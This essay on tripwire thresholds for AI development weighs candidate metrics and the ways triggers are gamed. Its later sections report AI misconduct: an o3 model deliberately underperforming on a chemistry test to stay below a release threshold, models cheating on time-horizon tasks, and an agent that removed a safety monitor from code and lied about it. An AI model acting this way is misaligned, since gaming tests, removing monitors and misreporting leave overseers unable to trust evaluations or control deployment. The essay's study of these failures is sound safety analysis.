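By the day of the ruling, some regions had more than 1,000 weekly infections per 100,000 people, ten times the old threshold, according to Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Final decisions on the Federal Emergency Brake*. But the brake had lapsed five months earlier, and politicians were again arguing about what to do. Reviving it unchanged would have been a mistake, because vaccination had weakened the link between infections and serious illness. Germany had already made hospital admissions its main indicator in September.

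### Ebola without a trigger

The World Health Organization (WHO) has no numerical threshold for declaring an international health emergency. Its director-general decides, on the advice of a committee, whether an event is extraordinary, threatens other countries and may need a coordinated response. Guinea's Ebola outbreak became public in March 2014 and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. In June, Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity working there, said the outbreak was out of control. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. The epidemic killed over 11,000 people in total.

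Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press in 2015 showed that senior officials had hesitated to declare an emergency partly because doing so might anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. The same year, an independent panel appointed by WHO criticised the delay and proposed an intermediate level of alert, so that the organisation wouldn't have to choose between declaring a full emergency and declaring nothing.

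A trigger could have overcome that reluctance. If WHO had promised to declare an emergency once an outbreak had more cases than any earlier Ebola outbreak, it would have declared one in June, about seven weeks sooner. But this threshold is easy to pick with hindsight, and counting cases was difficult when families hid the sick. A lower threshold might have triggered a declaration in April, but reported cases in Guinea dipped that spring, so officials might then have stood down before the worst of the epidemic. A declaration doesn't send doctors or build wards, so an earlier one would have helped only if governments had responded.

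### Why some triggers worked better than others

The reactor shutdown and the 15-minute market halt have the best records. Both rely on a measurement that someone can read almost immediately, and both start an action that does little harm if the alarm is false and is easy to undo.

| Trigger | Delay in the index | Cost of a false alarm | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown | Seconds or less | Lost electricity sales | Yes, by restarting |
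| US 15-minute halt | About a second | 15 minutes of trading | Yes |
| China's closure for the day | Seconds | Investors can't sell until the next day | Yes, but only the next day |
| German brake | A week or more | Lost schooling, income and contact | Partly |
| Bank closure | Months | Owners lose a bank that might have recovered | No |

These features affect where people are willing to set the threshold. Congress did not want to close healthy banks, so it set the closure threshold at 2% capital, when few banks could still recover and much of the insurance fund's money had already gone. A milder action can start earlier, and the same law requires a recovery plan at a higher level of capital, though the record after 2007 suggests that even this was too late for most banks.

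Another advantage of a physical index, such as reactor pressure, is that it doesn't respond to people's expectations, whereas a share price can fall because traders fear a trading halt. But a physical index can still measure the wrong thing, as the water level in the pressurizer did at Three Mile Island.

Reversible actions that do little harm also let people correct a bad threshold. American exchanges took 24 years, from 1988 to 2012, to settle on thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%, and they learned from one halt that came too early and one crash that triggered no halt. Each of those mistakes lasted less than a day. Bank regulators waited 16 years for a crisis large enough to test their thresholds, and by the end of 2010 more than 300 failures had cost the insurance fund almost $60 billion.

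## Which measurements of AI could act as triggers?

AI developers could monitor quantities ranging from the size of a training run to the number of accidents, but none gives a reading of danger that is as quick and easy to check as reactor pressure or a share price. A good measurement would be available before the harm, vary little when repeated, be checkable by outsiders and closely track the danger it stands for. No candidate does well on all four criteria, and those available earliest tend to be the least closely related to the harm.

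### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the main stage of training a standard language model, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer knows both numbers before training starts, so a trigger based on compute can activate before the model exists. Outsiders can estimate compute from a company's chips and electricity use, and an auditor with access to the company's records could check it closely.

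A trigger based on training computation becomes less reliable over time because developers keep learning to train equally good models with less computation. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI of how fast training methods become more efficient. If the estimate refers to how long it takes for the computation needed for a given quality of model to halve, its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. After two years, a developer could then match a model at the threshold with somewhere between a third and a fortieth of the computation, and the trigger wouldn't fire. A regulator could lower the threshold every year to compensate, but nobody knows the right rate within that range.

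Training compute also excludes the computation used to run a model after training. In an interview summarised in Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that a model's abilities now depend on how much of this computation it uses. A model that fails to solve a problem in a minute may solve it if the user pays for a day of reasoning.

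*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concludes that compute is at best an initial filter. A compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and make testers examine many large models that have none. These errors are tolerable if crossing the threshold only leads to more tests, as with the readiness trigger in Bangladesh, but crossing it would be a poor reason to stop a project.

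### Tests of dangerous ability

Triggers could also be based on tests for dangerous abilities. Testers might ask a model to correct a laboratory protocol, for example, or to break into a simulated company network. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers' safety policies rely on thresholds of this kind, because ability is easier to measure than risk and more closely linked to risk than compute is.

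How much warning such a test gives depends on whether testers count single steps or completed attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models a cyberattack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so the chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances at each step. One test it draws on simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps. A model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would complete about 3% of attacks, rising to 19% at 95% per step and 72% at 99%. A designer who tests single steps should therefore set the threshold well below the level that looks alarming. Counting only completed attacks may give very little warning, because the success rate stays near zero and then climbs quickly.

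Models with the same test score can also pose very different amounts of danger, because harm depends on more than ability. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that each succeeds and h is the damage per success. They then adjust for how the developer releases the model. Expected harm is lower than with general access if only vetted customers can use the model, and it can be higher if anyone can download the model and strip out its safeguards.

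They acknowledge that their figures for cyber risk are illustrative assumptions, and they found the evidence on biology too thin to derive a threshold. They also show that developers define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns the additional harm it would cause, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's.

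Many of the tests are private, which makes the results hard to check, though some outsiders do take part. According to the LessWrong essay, government and private evaluators tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but OpenAI's published safety report listed no outside evaluator for the model's ability to speed up AI research.

### Showing an ability and ruling it out

A model that completes the simulated break-in has shown that it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time to reason. Researchers call the work of getting a model to perform at its best elicitation, and the better it is done, the more testers can learn from a failure.

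People can easily overlook an AI model's abilities. In 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a mathematician then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, to reproduce the result. Knowing that a disproof existed may have helped, but it would still have been wrong to assume that the public model couldn't do this because nobody had seen it do so.

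Failed tests also can't rule out a low success rate. If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100 failures, the rate could therefore still be about 3%, and an attacker who made 200 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. This calculation assumes that the attacker uses the same instructions and tools as the testers. An attacker who finds better ones could succeed more often than the tests suggest, however many were run.

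A trigger can fire when testers show that a model has an ability, or when they can no longer rule it out. Waiting for proof means missing some abilities, because testers may not try hard enough to find them before a criminal does. Firing whenever testers are unsure causes more false alarms, and someone has to judge how much effort is enough to rule an ability out. Brown suggests plotting performance against the computation used on each attempt, or setting an explicit limit on it. A trigger needs at least a stated limit, since otherwise testers could change the result by using more or less computation, even if they didn't mean to distort it.

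### Time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model starts to fail. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run models on the same tasks. They then fit a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵏ)

where H is the 50% time horizon and k controls how sharply success drops off as tasks get longer. If H is 8 hours and k is 1, the model completes half of the 8-hour tasks, 80% of the 2-hour tasks and 10% of the 72-hour tasks. Which success rate matters depends on the danger. A thief who can try a hundred times may be happy with 10%.

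In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gave roughly four months.

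A trigger could tolerate errors of this size, because at a doubling time of four months, a 20% error in the horizon is about five or six weeks of progress. A larger problem is that the tasks are now too short. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. METR tested that model in March. If the trend continued, the best models would have reached about 64 hours by November, but METR couldn't confirm this with its existing tasks. In June METR described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust, and its public tracker had no newer measurement in early September.

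The LessWrong essay proposes that developers halt when the 50% horizon passes two months, about as long as a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. Two months is about 340 working hours, 21 times the 16-hour limit up to which METR trusts its results. If the horizon doubles every three to four months, it would grow from 16 to 340 hours in about 13 to 18 months. Somebody would have to build and time a new set of tasks within that period, and timing even one of them would take a skilled person two months. A lower threshold would be easier to measure, but models might already have passed it.

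The tasks also have clear instructions and easily scored results, unlike much real work. A long horizon in software shows that a model can work alone for a long time, but not that it can help somebody grow a virus. The index is better suited to dangers that depend on sustained work by the model itself, such as automated hacking or AI research.

### Log-perplexity and Pachocki's proposal

Developers have long tracked another number, which they can compute while a model is still in training. A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

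log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Lower scores are better, and the test text has to be new to the model. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0, and one that gave each a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that most of a model's potential comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a huge body of data, and that later training mainly brings it out. Progress in prediction should therefore be a better long-run guide than tests that soon become too easy for models. The table gives his levels, with the typical probability of a correct token calculated from the formula.

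| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | More new abilities expected, of unknown kinds |

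OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. According to Pachocki, as reported by The Free Press Journal, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread after the company moved to a model at about 0.76. He thinks research on AI itself could speed up in the same way, with many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. He also expects current methods of checking models' behaviour to work less well as models become more aware of being tested. AI will probably help with monitoring too, but he doubts it will help enough to keep up.

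He therefore proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would have to define a concrete milestone for this, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He would also like a framework for the limits that follow the first.

Pachocki's proposal would create a trigger that stops development and a rule for resuming it, but several parts are missing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also didn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it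 or who would verify it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to the limits.

### How far can log-perplexity drift from ability?

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes four weaknesses that Pachocki listed himself. Developers use different test data and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Predicting the next token isn't a task anyone cares about for its own sake. The score leaves out improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low the score can go, because part of any text is unpredictable.

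For a trigger, the most serious of these is that the index leaves out later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. During that time, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length before answering, and METR's time horizon rose about sixtyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A trigger set a little below GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all of this progress. Log-perplexity started falling quickly again with GPT-5.3, so the index may be more useful now than it was between 2023 and 2025, but another advance in later training could again improve ability without changing the index much.

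Companies' scores are hard to compare partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total score of 200. If one developer's system splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the first model scores 0.8 per token and the second scores 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but wouldn't remove the advantage of a company whose training data resembles the test. OpenAI's test consists of code from its own internal codebase, which favours models trained heavily on code. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph doesn't correct for a change in how its own models divide text.

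These obstacles can be overcome. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026), a Japanese news item, reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's head of AI, who supported OpenAI's initiative, cautioned that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. It also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. They are right, but their objection matters less for a safety limit, since a model can be dangerous without being accurate about everything.

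It is hard to choose a threshold because the floor, the lowest possible score, is unknown. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring large gains in intelligence, so equal improvements in the index may bring very different increases in danger.

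Other researchers disagreed about what the numbers could be used for. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. This is a strong objection to using the levels as capability thresholds, because OpenAI matched abilities to scores only after seeing the abilities. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worried that the graph's shape was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but says OpenAI admits that its test data is small. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed perplexity as a natural number to track and set limits on. Another person at METR, who posts as Tenobrus, wasn't sure it was the right measure for slowing development but thought it much better than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

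Tenobrus's comparison is a good reason to prefer log-perplexity to compute as an early warning. A more efficient training method lowers a model's log-perplexity score even if the company uses no more chips. A reasonable trigger might start a new round of tests whenever the score falls by a set amount, even if no one knows what the tests will find. Stopping a company's work at a score of, say, 0.70 would require much better evidence that danger begins near that score.

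### The speed of AI research

Some developers also track whether AI is speeding up its own development. A "2x acceleration" means that progress that once took two years now takes one. This could be an important measure because faster research leaves less time to prepare for other dangers.

It is hard to work out how much of any acceleration is due to AI. If AI makes programming ten times faster and programming takes up half of a research project, the project goes only 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. Researchers may then have to wait for computers to run their experiments, which cuts the gain further. A company may also speed up its research by hiring more people and buying more chips in the same year. According to Pachocki's post, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell much faster in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in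 compute and only partly to automation. Outsiders cannot rerun the year without AI assistance to check this.

Anterola and colleagues propose measuring overall AI progress, establishing its normal rate and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. Such a trigger would fire on dangerous acceleration without anyone having to identify the cause, but it would also fire if a company simply bought far more chips.

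Whether the measured acceleration crosses a 2x threshold depends on which estimates are compared. METR's January figures put the doubling time of the time horizon at 196 days for the whole series and 89 days since 2024, a ratio of 2.2. Replacing the 89 days with the later estimate of about four months lowers the ratio to 1.6. Neither ratio measures how much AI contributed to the acceleration.

A trend also takes time to measure. The LessWrong essay criticises a threshold in OpenAI's policy that requires progress at five times the usual rate for several months. If "several" means six, models will have made two and a half years of ordinary progress before the trigger fires. The essay adds that the policy doesn't define the unit of progress, and that recent gains from later training are even harder to measure than gains from pretraining. A lower threshold would fire sooner, but ordinary variation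 between models could set it off.

### Incidents and near misses

Actual accidents and crimes are the most direct evidence of harm, but they are also the last evidence to become available. A developer must first finish a model and put it to use, and then someone must notice the damage, trace it to the model and report it. Bank capital was a late signal for similar reasons. If a single event could kill many people, a trigger based on the first incident would come too late to prevent those deaths.

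A clean record is also weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 2%, there would be an 82% chance of going ten years without one. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail.

More common harms produce larger numbers, but those numbers are noisy. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. If AI added $20 billion a year to the worldwide cost, nobody could detect the increase in the total.

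Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they could give earlier warning. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, The Vanguard USA reports. A trigger could count events like this and restrict the model's use when they became too frequent. But the count could also rise because the company improved its monitoring and found more of them, or because people used the model more. If incidents triple while use grows tenfold, the total rises but the rate per task falls by 70%. A trigger would need a fixed definition of an incident, a record of how much people used the model and some check on how thoroughly the company searched.

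### How well can people monitor a model?

A model's danger depends on both what it can do and how well people can control it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Testers can set up tasks in which a model misbehaves and measure how often the monitor detects it, at a fixed rate of false alarms. If the detection rate fell from 95% to 80% in a year, the developer would have reason to restrict the model before any harm occurred.

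Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* shows that outsiders can at least review evidence of this kind. OpenAI had discovered that it had accidentally let automated graders score the written reasoning of recent models during some of their training. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. OpenAI concluded that the training hadn't damaged the monitoring, and Redwood, which researches how to control AI, mostly agreed.

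Success in staged tasks may not carry over to real ones, particularly if models can tell the difference, as Pachocki expects them to do more often. The index would then become less reliable as models became more capable. A poor result is still useful, because nobody should rely on a monitor to catch unknown misbehaviour if it misses misbehaviour the testers planted.

Compute and log-perplexity could trigger extra tests, because they are available early and a false alarm at that stage does little harm. Dangerous-capability tests and monitoring results are better grounds for restricting a model, if outsiders can repeat them. Time horizon could also be grounds for restrictions in the case of automated hacking and research, if someone builds longer tasks. The evidence doesn't yet support using any of these measurements as a hard trigger for an action as disruptive as halting development.

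| Index | What it measures | How early | Noise | Can outsiders check it? | How it departs from the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Before training | Low | Roughly, or closely with access to records | Efficiency improves, and users can spend more computation |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Performance on tasks related to a threat | During or after training | Moderate, and depends on elicitation | Yes, with access to the model and tests | Failure doesn't rule out the ability, and harm depends on release |
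| Time horizon | Length of task a model completes at a set success rate | After training | Moderate, but unreliable above 16 hours on METR's tasks | Yes, with access to the model | Most tasks are tidy software problems |
| Log-perplexity | Prediction of unseen text | During training | Low on fixed data, though OpenAI's test set is small | Only with shared data and access to the base model | Later training adds ability without lowering the score |
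| Research acceleration | Speed of AI progress against a baseline | After months of faster progress | High | Partly | More chips or staff can also speed up progress |
| Incidents and near misses | Harm or failures of control in use | After the event, though near misses can come before serious harm | High | Only if companies report them | Counts rise with use and with better detection |
| Monitorability | How often monitors notice staged misbehaviour | Before release | Depends on the staged tasks | Yes, with access to the model and its reasoning | Models may behave differently outside tests |

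## Who can game a trigger, and how?

The errors in that table would arise even if everybody were honest, but a trigger also gives people a reason to tamper with the index. A farmer who gets paid when the rain fails wants a low reading. A company that has to stop work when a test score is high wants a low score or no test. Officials who declare that a threshold has been crossed can have interests of their own. And an AI model, unlike a river, can behave differently when it is being tested.

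### People who collect the money

Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, two farmers from Springfield in south-east Colorado, defrauded federal crop insurance that pays when rainfall is below normal. According to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, they and others tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017. Esch covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires or tipped over their collection buckets. Jagers usually laid a disc blade from a plough over a gauge in Lamar. Some of the gauges belonged to the federal weather agency. Super Punch's *Ranchers convicted of tampering with rain gauges to defraud the federal government* (2024), a blog post that quotes CBS, lists other gauges that the group allegedly damaged, five in Colorado and three in Kansas.

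Both men pleaded guilty. Jagers got six months in prison and Esch two, and together they had to pay $3.1 million in restitution. They agreed to pay another $3.5 million to settle civil claims, without admitting anything beyond their guilty pleas. About $500,000 was due to the estate of a whistleblower who had sued them on the government's behalf. The penalties were large, but they came more than six years after the tampering ended. We also can't tell from one prosecution how many other people have tampered with gauges without being caught.

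An insurer can check each gauge against radar, satellites and nearby gauges, since a dry gauge in the middle of a storm looks odd. Reactor designers similarly use voting among several sensors, but their calculations rely on the sensors failing independently. These farmers chose which gauges would fail, and the blog alone lists eight. Voting is a weaker defence against a group that can drive to several gauges in an afternoon and tamper with them.

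The structure of the payout also matters, because a cheat gains much less by nudging a reading when the payout changes gradually than when it jumps at a threshold. The best protection, where designers can get it, is an index that the beneficiary can't manipulate, such as the pressure inside a hurricane.

### Officials who declare the crossing

Sometimes the measurement is sound but a government doesn't want the result announced. Food agencies classify hunger on a five-phase scale called the IPC. An area reaches the top phase, famine, when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger and related disease. A famine classification embarrasses the government, especially if its army is blocking the roads.

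The analysts usually work with that government, which can refuse to endorse the result, hold back data or keep survey teams out. In 2021 Ethiopia's government declined to endorse an IPC analysis that put more than 350,000 people in and around Tigray in the worst phase. In December 2024 Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC just before its Famine Review Committee reported famine in five areas. Sudanese officials called the work unreliable. The data were poor, as they are in any war, but the government was partly responsible for that.

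The committee published its findings anyway, so a review body that doesn't need the government's consent is a real defence. But it can't do much about missing surveys. If nobody can count the deaths, an area may meet all three thresholds without anyone being able to show it.

Discretionary decisions can be gamed too. In the United States, a state's governor asks for federal disaster aid and the president decides whether to declare a disaster, with no binding threshold. Garrett and Sobel (2003), in *The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments*, found that in the 1990s, states that were more politically important to the president got more declarations. Spending was higher in election years and in states whose members of Congress sat on the committees overseeing the relief agency. They estimated from their models that nearly half of all disaster relief was explained by politics rather than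 need.

That share depends on how well the models captured need, and a politically important state may have suffered in ways the data missed. The figure is still striking. This kind of gaming also leaves much less evidence than a cut wire or silicone in a rain gauge, so it is much harder to prove that a particular president would have refused the same request from a less politically useful state. Making the president publish criteria beforehand and reasons afterwards would help, but it would also make the discretionary system more like a presumptive trigger.

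### Why a company may not want to know

A company bound by a trigger can avoid it without falsifying anything. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability with probability p, and testing finds it with probability d. Declaring the ability costs the company C in delay and lost sales. Missing it costs the company L, its expected loss from lawsuits and embarrassment if the truth comes out. The company's expected cost is

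p × [dC + (1 − d)L] = p × [L + d(C − L)]

If C is larger than L, the company's expected cost rises with d, so better testing makes the company worse off. For example, if p = 0.5, C = 100 and L = 20, the expected cost is 46 with a thorough test that finds the ability 90% of the time and 26 with a quick test that finds it 40% of the time. If missing the ability would cause society a loss of 500, society's expected loss, including the company's delay, is 70 with the thorough test and 170 with the quick one.

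All of these numbers are invented, and the model leaves out staff who care about safety for its own sake, but it does show where the pressure comes from. Removing that pressure requires lowering C, raising L or having someone outside the company do the testing.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers the best testimony that this pressure exists. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was a set of if-then commitments, and until 2026 it implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that declaring one of the higher thresholds crossed could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and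 to declare that safeguards were on track.

Karnofsky was giving his own views, and he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, list the incentive not to declare a crossing among Anthropic's own justifications for the new policy. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) instead emphasises that models had approached some thresholds without clearly passing them, a "zone of ambiguity" that its tests couldn't resolve. The two accounts fit together, because pressure matters most when the evidence is unclear and people can reach the more convenient answer without lying.

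The insider's claim that Anthropic's promise was distorting its judgement is awkward to admit, which counts in its favour, but it was also convenient for a company that was giving up the promise. I think the mechanism is credible mainly because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. Any firm that grades its own test and faces serious consequences for failing would have the same incentive.

Experience with a threshold where C was lower fits this explanation, since a low C makes it more acceptable to err towards a declaration. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse although it couldn't show that the threshold had been passed, and it later described the costs as reasonable.

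In 2026 Anthropic lowered C for the higher thresholds by dropping the implied pause. Karnofsky expects this to make the company's risk assessments more honest, and it may. But an honest assessment could then lead to no action, as often happened with American bank supervisors' watch lists. Williams and Freund also point out that keeping the pause and its escape clause would have shifted the gaming to that clause, since Anthropic could have avoided pausing by arguing that its model added little to the risk from its rivals.

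### Weak tests, moved thresholds and vague words

Companies' published documents show the less obvious ways of avoiding a trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

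The researchers graded only what companies wrote, so the scores measure how much room companies left themselves, not whether anyone used it. The researchers also marked down discretionary wording by design, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the policy of G42, which came third.

Companies had plenty of room to game the testing. Five of the 12 scored zero on showing that their testers would work as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a real attacker would. Seven scored 10% or less on committing to a regular testing schedule. Anthropic got full marks for its schedule, though in 2024 it had relaxed the interval from three months of accumulated improvements to six. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says in its changelog that the shorter interval had made teams test often instead of testing well. That reason is sensible, but a company that just wanted fewer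 tests would give it too.

Outside testers are the obvious remedy, but all 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what those testers publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the write-up because METR had received sensitive information. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, and there is no sign that OpenAI changed the findings. An insurer would still hesitate to accept METR as an independent calculation agent on those terms.

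A company can also move the threshold. Stelling and colleagues tracked changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. Anthropic's changelog covers changes there, as does a comparison by Williams and Freund.

| Developer and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from historical rates |
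| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| xAI, dangerous abilities | A draft with specific capability thresholds | A final version without them |
| Anthropic, autonomous replication | Crossing requires stronger safeguards | Crossing leads to more testing and faster preparation |
| Anthropic, AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at automating an entry-level researcher's job | One threshold, at doubling the pace of AI progress |

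The timing of some changes looks bad. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model exceeded the cyber thresholds in the company's draft policy. The final policy, published in August, omitted those thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards and also narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the threats in question didn't depend on insiders stealing a model. Karnofsky adds that staff had disagreed all along about whether the standard covered such insiders.

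A change to a threshold can be both convenient and right. Hassan's work on the Jamuna showed that a threshold may need correcting after one season, and a ban on corrections would make mistakes permanent. Outsiders need a way to tell a correction from a retreat, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies publish each change with its reasons. Anthropic already does this, and in April 2026 it published a clarification of its AI research threshold after readers found the wording unclear (Anthropic, 2026). A stronger defence would be to borrow Kydland and Prescott's idea of a delay and apply a new threshold only to models whose training began after the change.

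Vague wording is the easiest method, because a company doesn't have to move a threshold it never specified. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on giving numerical thresholds for risk. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help to a weapon-maker would be meaningful. None set a numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as the highest acceptable success rate for people trying to get around them. Many promises to pause said only that the company "may consider" doing so. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places between its two versions.

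Some policies tie the threshold to competitors' models. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a rival's equally dangerous model could keep the trigger from firing even if Meta did nothing.

The law can make vagueness more attractive, because a developer with a precise policy is easier to fine than one that only promised to do what seemed appropriate. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer breaks its own published policy, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The fine is also small compared with the sales a developer would lose by delaying a flagship model, so it adds little to L.

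### Models that behave differently under test

An AI system can also game the tests it is given. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. Anthropic's policy similarly concedes that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

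In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against deception before acting, then put them in situations that gave them an incentive to break those rules covertly. The training greatly reduced covert rule-breaking. It also made the models more likely to mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert rule-breaking. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model takes a situation to be real.

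In one case from that work, which closely resembles the problem with triggers, OpenAI's o3 model read in a staged document that a model would not be released if it did too well on a chemistry test. It noted the limit in its written reasoning, then deliberately gave wrong answers to stay below it. The researchers set up the situation to see whether this could happen, so it is weak evidence of how often models underperform in ordinary tests. But it shows that a model can aim to stay below a threshold it has read about, even when no one at the company wants it to.

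Models can also distort a measurement by cheating, which usually makes them look more capable. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the estimate depended mostly on how it treated the runs in which the model tried to cheat.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
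| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

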